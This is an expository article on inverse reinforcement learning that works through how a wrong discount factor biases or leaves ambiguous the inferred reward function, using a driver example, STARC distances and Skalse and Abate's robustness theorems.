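# Sensitivity of inverse reinforcement learning to a misspecified discount factor

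## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what does the discount factor do in it?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to everything that can happen, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the behaviour is observed and the reward function is unknown. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the problem and recognised that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

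By then, economists had been estimating preferences from sequences of choices for more than a decade, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields have arrived at much the same mathematics. They also describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which engineers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters. The function covers how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Route quality improved by 16 to 24 percent.

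Inferring someone's rewards from their behavior requires an assumption about how patient they are. A driver who takes the longer road may like the road itself, or may care about something at the end of it. The discount factor specifies how much later rewards count relative to sooner ones, and in most applications it is a guess.

### Markov decision processes

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

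Suppose a driver is leaving work in the evening, and the three states are work, shop and home. The driver can go straight home, for a reward of 2, or stop at the shop, which is a nuisance (a reward of −1), and then come home with dinner (a reward of 4). Once home, the driver stays there and every further reward is 0.

The discounted return G adds up the rewards along a path, and multiplies each by γ once for every step of delay:

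G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Going straight home has a return of 2. The detour has a return of −1 + 4γ, which is 2.6 for a driver with γ = 0.9 and only 1 for a driver with γ = 0.5. The patient driver therefore stops to shop and the impatient one goes straight home, even though they have the same reward function. An observer who sees a driver go straight home cannot tell whether the driver is impatient or dislikes shops.

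Two more quantities recur throughout the subject. The value function Vπ(s) is the return that an agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows π. The Q-function Qπ(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on:

Qπ(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γVπ(s′)]

where the expectation E runs over the possible next states s′. A star marks the values under the best possible policy. For the patient driver at work, Q\* is 2.6 for the shop and 2 for home, so V\* is 2.6.

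### The horizon

If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its discounted return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which equals the undiscounted return from 1/(1−γ) steps. This number of steps is the horizon, a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) treats the discount factor and the planning horizon as nearly interchangeable, since both determine how much future rewards count.

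An agent with discount factor γ has a horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, so a small change in γ matters more the closer γ is to 1. Raising γ from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the horizon from 50 steps to 100, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 lengthens the horizon only from 2 steps to about 2.04.

A reward's weight falls gradually with delay, with no sharp cutoff at the horizon. An agent with γ = 0.99 gives a reward 100 steps away about 37 percent of its full weight, while an agent with γ = 0.98 gives it about 13 percent. The horizon in real time also depends on how long a step lasts. For γ = 0.99, it is a little over three months if a step is a day, and less than two minutes if a step is a second.

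### Three models of how wants become behaviour

To infer rewards from behaviour, an algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is a rule for how rewards produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that most of the literature relies on one of three such models.

Ng and Russell used the simplest model, optimality, in which the demonstrator (the person or agent under observation) only takes actions that maximise Q\*(s, a). Under this model, the patient driver goes to the shop every evening.

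Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, and makes expensive mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in s, and β is a positive number that sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 1 the patient driver stops at the shop on about 65 percent of evenings, and at β = 5 on about 95 percent.

Maximum causal entropy changes the goal itself. The demonstrator maximises

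E[Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ)))]

where H(π(s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s) is the entropy of the policy in state s, a measure of how random the choice there is, and α is the weight on it. The best policy for this goal again has the exponential form, with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" Q-function in place of Q\*:

Qsoft(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γα log Σ exp(Qsoft(s′, a′)/α)]

The two noisy models agree for the driver whenever α = 1/β, because the driver has only one real decision to make. They differ when more decisions follow. A Boltzmann demonstrator values the future as if every later choice would be perfect, while the soft Q-function gives extra credit to states from which several good options remain open. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a choice between a direct train and a route with several changes, which is slightly faster if no connection fails. A traveller with limited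 powers of planning may well prefer the direct train, and the entropy term roughly captures that caution.

Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. Rawat and Rust explain that economists assume people always choose what is best for them, but the observer cannot see everything they care about at the time. If these hidden factors follow a particular bell-like distribution (the type 1 extreme value distribution), the choices look random to the observer, in the proportions that maximum causal entropy predicts. The same formula therefore applies whether the noise in the data comes from the demonstrator's mistakes or from factors the observer cannot see.

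All three models contain γ and assume exponential discounting, which applies the same factor at every step. This assumption is doubtful for humans, and nobody thinks any of the models is literally true of people. Misspecification is the gap between the assumed model and the process that produced the data, and a wrong discount factor is one case of it.

### Copying someone and understanding them

People use inverse reinforcement learning either to acquire a skill from an expert or to find out which reward function a natural system is optimising. These two uses have very different requirements. Ng and Russell mentioned both, and Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call them apprenticeship learning and preference elicitation.

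When the purpose is to imitate an expert, the learned reward function is only a means and need not match what the expert cares about. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. A robot could copy the expert's turns, but a reward function built on the key features of those routes generalises better. Abbeel and Ng (2004) state in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but that the policy it produces performs nearly as well as the expert's when measured by that unknown reward function.

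Preference elicitation, unlike imitation, aims to recover the reward function itself. Rawat and Rust describe a case from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has seldom varied it. Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then calculated what the owners would do, and how well off they would be, under other taxes. A perfect copy of existing behaviour would not have been enough for these calculations. An error in the inferred reward can make them wrong even if the reward still reproduces that behaviour.

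### When two reward functions amount to the same thing

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so requiring an algorithm to find the true one is too strict. A more sensible test is whether the inferred reward gives the same policy ordering as the true reward. The policy ordering ranks all policies by J(π), the expected return of policy π averaged over starting states. Matching this ordering is a stronger standard than matching the best policy, since two reward functions can share a best policy but rank all the others differently. In complicated environments, where nobody can compute the best policy, the rest of the ranking matters a good deal.

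Some changes to a reward function leave the ordering of policies unchanged. One is positive scaling, such as doubling every reward, which doubles every return. Another is S′-redistribution, which shifts reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose the shop is closed one evening in five. Adding 1 to the reward for finding it open and subtracting 4 from the reward for finding it closed leaves the expected reward unchanged (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0), so every policy's expected return stays the same.

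The reward change that matters most for the discount factor is potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* as a way of giving a learning agent helpful hints without altering its task. Potential shaping uses any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every transition from s to s′.

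If the shop has a potential of 10 and the other two places have a potential of 0, with γ = 0.9, driving to the shop earns 9 more than before, so its reward rises from −1 to 8. Driving home from the shop earns 10 less, so its reward falls from 4 to −6. The return of the detour is still 8 + 0.9 × (−6) = 2.6, and the return of going straight home is still 2, even though the new rewards describe a person who loves going to the shop and hates coming home with dinner.

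The general argument takes a few lines. Along any path, shaping adds the following to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. Φ is bounded because there are finitely many states, and γⁿ shrinks towards zero, so over an infinite path the new return is the old return minus Φ(s₀). The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same.

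The terms cancel only if the shaping term and the return use the same γ. A wrong discount factor causes errors because the two values then differ and the terms no longer cancel.

Ng and colleagues also showed that, without more knowledge of the environment, potential shaping and positive scaling are the only safe changes to a reward function, because any other change may make some suboptimal policy look best. If the transition probabilities are known, S′-redistribution is also safe. Skalse and Abate proved that, for given transition probabilities and a given γ, two reward functions have the same policy ordering if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. Adding a constant c to every reward is a case of potential shaping, with Φ equal to c/(γ−1) everywhere.

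Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, under Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, two demonstrators behave identically exactly when their rewards differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither change affects the ordering of policies, so an algorithm with the right model, the right parameters and unlimited data will recover the true ordering, even though it cannot recover the true reward function. Behaviour is less informative under optimality, because a driver who always shops shows that −1 + 4γ is more than 2, but not by how much.

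### Why the discount factor comes from outside

That result assumes the correct γ is known, as do most algorithms. Xu and colleagues list well over a dozen papers that assume a known discount factor or horizon. Rawat and Rust report that economists also often treat the discount factor as known, but sometimes estimate it.

There is a good mathematical reason for the habit. Rawat and Rust point out that if a demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model with α = 1, one reward always fits the behaviour perfectly. It gives each action log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. For a driver who shops on 65 percent of evenings, this reward is about −0.44 for the turn towards the shop, −1.04 for the turn towards home, and 0 for everything afterwards. The soft value of every state is then log Σ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0. Because the discount factor multiplies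 zero, the fit is as good with γ = 0.5 as with γ = 0.99. The behaviour therefore doesn't constrain γ without more data or a further assumption about the reward.

Someone therefore has to choose a value for γ. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of their work, Skalse and Abate (2023) say that this choice is often somewhat arbitrary, and that it can be hard to establish afterwards which value a demonstrator really used. Published estimates do not help much when the demonstrators are people, because estimates of human discount rates vary fairly widely. Computational convenience also favours a smaller γ, because the simplest method for computing a value function converges very slowly when γ is close to 1.

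Three discount factors are therefore involved. The demonstrator's own is γ, and the inference algorithm uses an assumed discount factor, γ̂, in its place. The evaluation discount factor, γₑ, is used to compare the inferred reward with the true one. Xu and colleagues set γₑ equal to γ, so they judge the inferred reward using the demonstrator's own discount factor. Skalse and Abate let γₑ take any value, which also covers a planner who learns what people want from their hurried daily choices and then applies it to decisions over decades.

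## How does a wrong discount factor change the inferred reward?

Shaping the driver's rewards with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 at the shop did not change the detour's value of 2.6. But for someone with a discount factor of 0.8, the detour is worth −1 + 0.8 × 4 = 2.2 under the original rewards and 8 − 0.8 × 6 = 3.2 under the shaped rewards. The difference of 1 equals the potential, 10, times the difference between the discount factors, 0.1.

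### The leftover reward

If an algorithm assumes γ̂, it cannot distinguish reward functions that differ by shaping with γ̂. The effect of this shaping on someone who discounts with γ becomes visible when it is split into two parts:

γ̂Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ̂ − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is shaping with γ, which leaves the ranking under γ unchanged. The other part is a leftover reward for arriving in s′, equal to the potential of s′ times the error in the discount factor. Along a whole path, the shaping adds the following to the return under γ:

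−Φ(s₀) + (γ̂ − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The first term is the same for every policy. The rest depends on which states the agent visits, so it can change the ranking of policies, but only if the potential differs between states. If the potential is the same everywhere, the rest is also the same for every policy.

According to Skalse and Abate, the effect arises because shaping moves reward earlier or later, and a later reward has to be larger to make up for the delay. How much larger depends on the discount factor, so an adjustment that is exactly right at γ̂ is slightly too large or too small at γ.

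*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that a maximum causal entropy demonstrator's choices depend only on the differences between the values of the actions available in a state. Shaping with γ̂ lowers all these values by Φ(s) if they are computed with γ̂, so the choices stay the same. If they are computed with γ, the values of actions that lead to different states change by different amounts, so the choices can change.

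### An example with three states

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a three-state environment. The agent starts in s₀ and can go to s₂ either directly or through s₁. Suppose the direct route has a reward of 1, each step of the detour has a reward of 0, and nothing more happens after s₂. The demonstrator's discount factor is γ = 0.95, and the algorithm assumes γ̂ = 0.94.

The direct route is worth 1 and the detour 0, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 goes straight to s₂ about 73 percent of the time. The true reward function fits this behaviour perfectly. For any number X, so does a reward function that gives −0.94X for the step from s₀ to s₁ and X for the step from s₁ to s₂. This is shaping with a potential of −X at s₁ and 0 elsewhere. Under γ̂ the detour is still worth −0.94X + 0.94X = 0, but under γ it is worth −0.94X + 0.95X = 0.01X.

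| X | Reward for s₀ → s₁ | Reward for s₁ → s₂ | Detour's worth at 0.94 | Detour's worth at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | −47 | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | −94 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 200 | −188 | 200 | 0 | 2 |

The direct route is worth 1 in every row. Once X exceeds 100, the detour is worth more than the direct route under the demonstrator's own discount factor. At X = 200, the inferred reward, used with that discount factor, predicts a detour 73 percent of the time, although the demonstrator favors the direct route.

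The extra rewards take 188 from the agent at one step and give it 200 at the next. With a discount factor of 0.94, their net value is zero, because 0.94 × 200 = 188, and it stays zero even if both amounts are a thousand times larger. If the discount factor is 0.95 instead, the net value is 2, and it grows in proportion to the amounts.

A smaller error in γ̂ raises the threshold but does not remove it. If the algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.949, the detour is worth 0.001X under γ, and the preference reverses once X exceeds 1,000. In general, the threshold is the true difference in value between the two routes divided by the error in γ̂. Observing the demonstrator for longer does not help, because the predicted behaviour under γ̂ is the same for every value of X.

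The three-state example shows why an algorithm with nearly the right discount factor may not produce a similar ordering of policies, as Skalse and Abate had presumed it would in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their later paper proves that this problem arises in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

The threshold can be much lower than 100. Suppose the agent can stay in s₁ indefinitely, with a true reward of 0 per step. Shaping with the same potential then adds 0.06X for every step spent there. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common belief that going round a loop generates no shaping reward, and staying in one place is the shortest possible loop. Under γ̂, the shaping rewards for staying exactly cancel the 0.94X penalty for entering. Under γ, they leave a surplus of 0.01X per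 step, which adds up to 0.2X over the demonstrator's horizon of 20 steps. Going to s₁ and staying there therefore beats the direct route when X exceeds 5.

If the assumed discount factor is too high, the signs reverse. With γ̂ = 0.96, the misleading reward functions give a reward of 0.96X for entering s₁ and a penalty of X for leaving it. Discounted to the time of entry, these sum to zero at a discount factor of 0.96 and to 0.01X at 0.95.

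### The same example in reverse

The true reward function, like the inferred one, can contain large rewards that cancel under the demonstrator's discount factor and so do not affect the demonstrator's behaviour.

Suppose the demonstrator still has γ = 0.95 but actually receives a reward of 190 for entering s₁ and −200 for leaving it. The detour is worth 190 − 0.95 × 200 = 0, so the demonstrator again goes straight to s₂ about 73 percent of the time. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.94 can fit this behavior with a reward of 1 for the direct route and 0 for everything else.

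At γₑ = 0.94, the inferred reward function still ranks the direct route first, by 1 to 0. Under the true reward function, the detour is worth 190 − 0.94 × 200 = 2, so it should come first. If the loan pays out 0.95Y and costs Y to repay, the detour is worth 0.01Y at 0.94, and the inferred ranking is wrong once Y exceeds 100. With an error of 0.001 in the discount factor, the threshold is again 1,000.

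An algorithm that penalizes large rewards would avoid the table's very large fitted rewards, but the penalty doesn't help here. The large rewards are the demonstrator's own, and demonstrators with loans on these terms behave identically whatever the size of the loan.

The wrong discount factor does no harm, however, if the aim is only to copy the demonstrator in the same environment. If a reward function fits the behaviour under γ̂, computing a policy from it with the same γ̂ and behavioural model reproduces that behaviour. In this example, the resulting policy goes straight to s₂ as often as the demonstrator does.

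### Ambiguity and bias

A wrong discount factor can lead to errors through ambiguity or bias. The inferred reward is ambiguous when many reward functions fit the behaviour equally well. Under the two noisy behavioural models, these reward functions all rank policies the same way at γ̂, but they can disagree at any other discount factor. Bias shifts the fit, so that even if only one reward function fits, it is the wrong one.

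Ambiguity can cause errors even when the algorithm is given the demonstrator's discount factor. Since the potential cannot be inferred from behaviour, many methods pick one reward function by a convention, called a normalisation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two normalisations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning.

Suppose the patient driver has γ = 0.9, the algorithm correctly assumes 0.9, and the convention sets the reward for coming home with dinner to 0. The reward for driving to the shop then has to be 2.6. This is harmless at 0.9, because the detour is worth 2.6 as before. But the same rewards give the wrong prediction for a hurried driver with a discount factor of 0.5. The convention has moved the value of dinner forward to the drive to the shop, where it isn't discounted, so the detour is still worth 2.6 and beats going straight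 home, which is worth 2. With the true rewards, the detour is worth only 1 to this driver, who would go straight home.

The size of the bias follows from a formula in Rawat and Rust. The reward log π(a | s), which fits a maximum causal entropy demonstrator with α = 1 at any discount factor, is the true reward shaped with the demonstrator's own soft value function V as the potential:

log π(a | s) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

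Here R(s, a) is the expected reward of action a in state s. An algorithm that assumes γ̂ can undo this shaping only with γ̂, by subtracting γ̂E[V(s′)] − V(s). What remains is

R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + (γ − γ̂)E[V(s′)]

Every reward function that fits under γ̂ equals R̂ in expectation, up to further shaping with γ̂. The extra term is the bias, which is proportional to the error in the discount factor and to the value of the states the action leads to. The same formula holds for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, with V\* in place of V.

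For the patient driver, being at the shop is worth 4, because dinner comes next. If the algorithm assumes γ̂ = 0.5, it infers a reward for driving to the shop of −1 + (0.9 − 0.5) × 4 = 0.6. The detour is then worth 0.6 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.6, which matches the behaviour exactly. So an observer who underestimates the driver's patience concludes that the driver likes going to the shop, when the driver actually dislikes it.

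The opposite mistake, assuming too high a discount factor, makes an impatient driver appear to dislike driving to the shop more than they do. If the driver's discount factor is 0.5 and the algorithm assumes 0.9, the inferred reward for driving to the shop is −1 + (0.5 − 0.9) × 4 = −2.6.

A wrong discount factor can bias the inferred reward even when only one reward fits the behaviour. Economists often make the fit unique by choosing an "anchor action" in each state and treating its reward as known. Suppose the observer knows that the reward is 2 for going straight home, 4 for coming home with dinner, and 0 for staying home. Only the reward for driving to the shop is unknown, and with γ̂ = 0.5 the only value that fits the patient driver is 0.6. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor can produce wrong rewards despite a perfect fit, but here every anchor is right and the discount factor alone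 causes the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) likewise notes that when the behavioural model is wrong, a normalised reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's actual reward.

The error leads to wrong predictions when circumstances change. If the shop runs out of food and nothing is waiting at home, the rewards for coming home with dinner and for going straight home both fall to 0. The driver's true reward for stopping is −1, so the driver would rather go straight home, but the inferred reward of 0.6 leads to the prediction that the driver will usually stop.

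The reverse three-state example is also a case of bias. Being in s₁ is worth −200 to the demonstrator because the loan is due. The bias in the reward for going there is therefore 0.01 × (−200) = −2, so the inferred reward is 188 instead of 190. With a discount factor of 0.94, this makes the detour worth 0 instead of 2. In the original example, s₁ and s₂ are both worth 0 to the demonstrator, so there is no bias and all of the error comes from ambiguity.

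Which of the two can distort the ranking of policies depends on how the three discount factors are related. For the two noisy behavioural models, the possibilities are:

| Discount factors | Can ambiguity change the ranking? | Can bias change it? |
|---|---|---|
| γ̂ = γ and γₑ = γ̂ | No | No |
| γ̂ = γ but γₑ ≠ γ̂ | Yes | No |
| γ̂ ≠ γ but γₑ = γ̂ | No | Yes |
| γ̂ ≠ γ and γₑ ≠ γ̂ | Yes | Yes |

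Under optimality, ambiguity can change the ranking in every row.

Lau (2024) studies the bias that can arise when economists fix the discount factor instead of estimating it. The paper develops a measure that estimates how much an inferred parameter would change per unit change in the discount factor, without refitting the model. In the anchored driver example this slope is −4, so raising γ̂ by 0.01 lowers the inferred reward for driving to the shop by 0.04.

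Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask more generally how much an error in the assumed model of a person can change the inferred reward. They assume that a single reward function fits best and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. Even where it holds, a small bias at γ̂ is reassuring only if the best fit is unique because of correct knowledge about the reward. If it is unique because of a convention, the ambiguity can still cause errors when someone uses the reward with another discount factor.

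## How large can the error be, and what has been proved?

In the three-state example, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor reversed a preference between two routes. Finding out how bad such errors can get in general requires a measure of how far an inferred reward function is from the true one.

### Why Euclidean distance misleads

A reward function can be written as a list of numbers, one for each transition. The Euclidean distance between two such lists is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan used this distance in their study of misspecified human models, but it has little to do with which policies a reward function favours.

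The patient driver's rewards are −1 for driving to the shop, 4 for coming home with dinner and 2 for going straight home. Multiplying all three by 1,000 gives a reward function that ranks every policy the same way but is about 4,578 away from the original. Multiplying the original rewards by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two reward functions only about 0.009 apart, although they rank the policies in opposite orders.

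The same thing happens with any reward function R that favours some policies over others. Multiplying R by a large positive constant can move it arbitrarily far without changing its policy ordering. For a small positive ε, εR and −εR are arbitrarily close together but have opposite orderings. Potential shaping causes a similar problem, since the potential of 10 at the shop moved the driver's rewards by a distance of about 13.5 without changing the ordering at γ = 0.9.

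### The STARC distance

Skalse and Abate want a distance that is small if and only if it would be safe to optimise the inferred reward in place of the true one. They use a STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance, from a family that Skalse and several colleagues introduced in 2023. Each STARC distance is defined for a particular environment and discount factor, here the evaluation discount factor γₑ. Computing it takes three steps.

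The first step removes the effects of potential shaping and S′-redistribution. These two changes can turn R into many other reward functions. The one with the smallest Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared rewards) is the canonical representative of R, written c(R). The table shows c(R) for the driver at γₑ = 0.9.

| Transition | Original reward | After shaping | Canonical representative |
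|---|---|---|---|
| Work → shop | −1 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Work → home | 2 | 2 | −0.17 |
| Shop → home | 4 | −6 | 0.15 |
| Staying at home | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |

The original and shaped rewards have the same canonical representative, although they seem to describe two very different people. In all three columns, the detour is worth 0.6 more than going straight home.

Finding the smallest reward function may be impractical in a large environment. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate instead choose any policy π and replace the reward for each action with the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γₑVπ(s′) − Vπ(s). If π is the policy of always going straight home, the driver's new reward is 0.6 for driving to the shop and 0 for everything else, and the shaped rewards give the same result.

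The second step removes differences of scale by dividing c(R) by its length. The result, s(R), has length 1 unless c(R) is zero. That happens when R is trivial, meaning that every policy has the same expected return.

The third step takes half the Euclidean distance between the two standardised reward functions:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

Two points on a sphere of radius 1 are at most 2 apart, so halving the distance between them gives a value between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means the two reward functions have the same policy ordering, and a value of 1 means their orderings are exactly opposite.

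For an example in between, suppose the driver chooses one of three shops and nothing happens afterwards. The true rewards for the shops are 5, 2 and 2. In this simple case, we find the canonical representative by subtracting the average, which gives 2, −1 and −1. Dividing by the length of this vector gives 0.82, −0.41 and −0.41. If the inferred rewards are 50, 50 and 20, the same steps give 0.41, 0.41 and −0.82. The two standardised vectors are 1 apart, and the STARC distance is half of that, 0.5.

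If θ is the angle between two standardised reward functions, the distance between them is sin(θ/2). A distance of 0.5 is a large error. It corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and also arises whenever one reward function is trivial and the other is not. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal reward functions, but their formula gives about 0.71 for an angle of 90 degrees.

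If there is only one decision to make, as in the three-state example, the distance can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. It is 0 if the same route is better under both reward functions, 1 if a different route is better under each, and 0.5 if the two routes are equally good under just one of them.

### What the distance means for a planner

The case for STARC rests on its connection to regret, which is how much a planner loses by relying on the wrong reward function. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the inferred one, with J₁ and J₂ as their expected returns. Suppose the planner switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high. A distance is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all reward functions and all switches of this kind,

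J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The left side is the planner's loss in true return. The bracket on the right is the gap in true return between the best and worst policies, so the inequality limits the loss to a fraction of that gap. When the distance is small, a policy switch that looks acceptable under R₂ can lose only a small fraction of the gap.

Soundness alone would allow a distance that is large even when nothing can go wrong. A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, some switch of this kind costs at least

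L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

Completeness also requires the distance between reward functions with the same ordering to be 0. A large distance then means that a planner could lose a lot.

In the three-shop example, the inferred rewards of 50, 50 and 20 make the first two shops equally good, so a planner may send the driver to the second. The true reward there is 2, compared with 5 at the first shop, and no choice could be worse. The distance of 0.5 reflects this danger, although the first shop is optimal under both reward functions.

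All STARC distances are sound and complete. For a given environment and γₑ, any two distances with both properties are within a constant factor of each other. Choosing another such distance could therefore change the exact numbers in the theorems below, but it could not eliminate the problem.

The best-known alternative is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021. However, two reward functions that differ only by S′-redistribution can have an EPIC distance of almost 1. The standard behavioural models predict the same behaviour for both, so under EPIC all of these models would fail even with every parameter set correctly.

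### When a behavioural model counts as robust

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. Let f be the assumed model and g the model that actually produced the behaviour. When only the discount factor is wrong, f and g differ only in that f uses γ̂ and g uses γ. If the demonstrator's reward is R, the demonstrations come from the policy g(R). With unlimited data, the algorithm finds some reward function R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R).

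The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
3. Every policy that g can produce is also a policy that f can produce.
4. f and g are not the same function.

Condition 1 is the main part of the definition. R₂ is the true reward and R₁ is a reward that the algorithm might infer from the resulting behaviour, so the condition limits the error to ε.

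Condition 2 imposes the same requirement when the model is right. Without it, a model with a serious flaw could pass by luck. Suppose f produces the same behaviour for two very different reward functions, so an algorithm that assumes f cannot tell them apart, but g never produces that behaviour. The algorithm would then never encounter the case it cannot handle.

Condition 3 ensures that the algorithm can always find a reward function that fits. Boltzmann rationality satisfies it when only γ is wrong, because any policy that gives every action a positive probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function, whatever the discount factor. Condition 4 only requires that some misspecification exists.

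The definition demands success for every possible reward function, so a single bad pair is enough to make a model fail.

### The theorems on the discount factor

The first result, Theorem 3.7 of *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treats two reward functions as either equivalent or not, without measuring the distance between them. It concerns behavioural models whose predictions are unchanged by potential shaping with their own discount factor. If such a model uses the wrong discount factor, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and therefore not guaranteed to have the same full policy ordering.

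The theorem holds in every non-trivial environment, meaning one where the choice of action affects the probabilities of the next state in at least one state. In a trivial environment, the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

Theorem 3.7 left open how different the two reward functions could be.

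Theorem 4 of the 2024 conference paper by Skalse and Abate closes this gap. It covers the same class of behavioural models and can be stated as follows:

If γ̂ ≠ γ, the model with γ̂ is not ε-robust to misspecification with the model with γ. This holds for every non-trivial environment, every γₑ and every ε below 0.5.

The class includes optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, and Skalse and Abate expect it to include nearly any model with exponential discounting. The theorem applies to any error in γ̂, however small, such as assuming a discount factor of 0.9499999 when the true one is 0.95. The conclusion also holds for any γₑ used to judge the inferred reward, including the demonstrator's discount factor and the algorithm's.

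A parallel theorem shows that the standard models are equally fragile when the algorithm assumes the wrong transition probabilities, even for only one action in one state. This is because S′-redistribution keeps an action's expected reward the same under one set of probabilities but can change it under another.

In the longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate restate Theorem 4 and add a stronger result for the case where γₑ differs from γ̂. Whatever behaviour the algorithm observes, the reward functions that fit it include pairs whose distance at γₑ is arbitrarily close to 1.

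### How the proof works

The proof requires a reward function R† (Skalse and Abate's notation) that affects behaviour at γₑ but not the behaviour predicted by a model with a different discount factor, γ₁.

To build R†, choose a state z that the agent can visit more often or less often depending on its policy. Such a state exists in every non-trivial environment. Then take the reward that comes from shaping with γ₁ alone, using a potential of 1 at z and 0 everywhere else. Each arrival in z earns γ₁, and each departure costs 1. (Staying in z counts as a departure followed by an arrival.)

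Let n(π) be the expected number of arrivals in z under policy π, with each arrival discounted at γₑ, and let p be the probability of starting in z. Every departure comes one step after an arrival, unless the agent started there, so the discounted number of departures is p + γₑn(π). The expected return of R† at γₑ is therefore

J†(π) = γ₁n(π) − [p + γₑn(π)] = (γ₁ − γₑ)n(π) − p

If γ₁ equals γₑ, the first term vanishes and every policy has the same return, as it should under shaping. If they differ, R† ranks policies by how often they reach z and −R† ranks them in reverse, so the distance between R† and −R† is 1.

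With discount factor γ₁, R† and −R† are both shaped versions of a reward function that is zero everywhere. A model that uses γ₁ therefore predicts the same behaviour for an agent who wants to visit z as often as possible and for one who wants to avoid it.

In the three-state example, let z be s₁, with γ₁ = 0.94 and γₑ = 0.95. R† gives 0.94 for entering s₁ and −1 for leaving it, so with discount factor γₑ the detour is worth 0.94 − 0.95 = −0.01 under R† and 0.01 under −R†. Standardising the reward functions divides out their scale, so the distance would still be 1 if the discount factors differed by one part in a billion.

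Since γ̂ and γ are different, at least one of them must differ from γₑ, and the rest of the proof depends on which one does.

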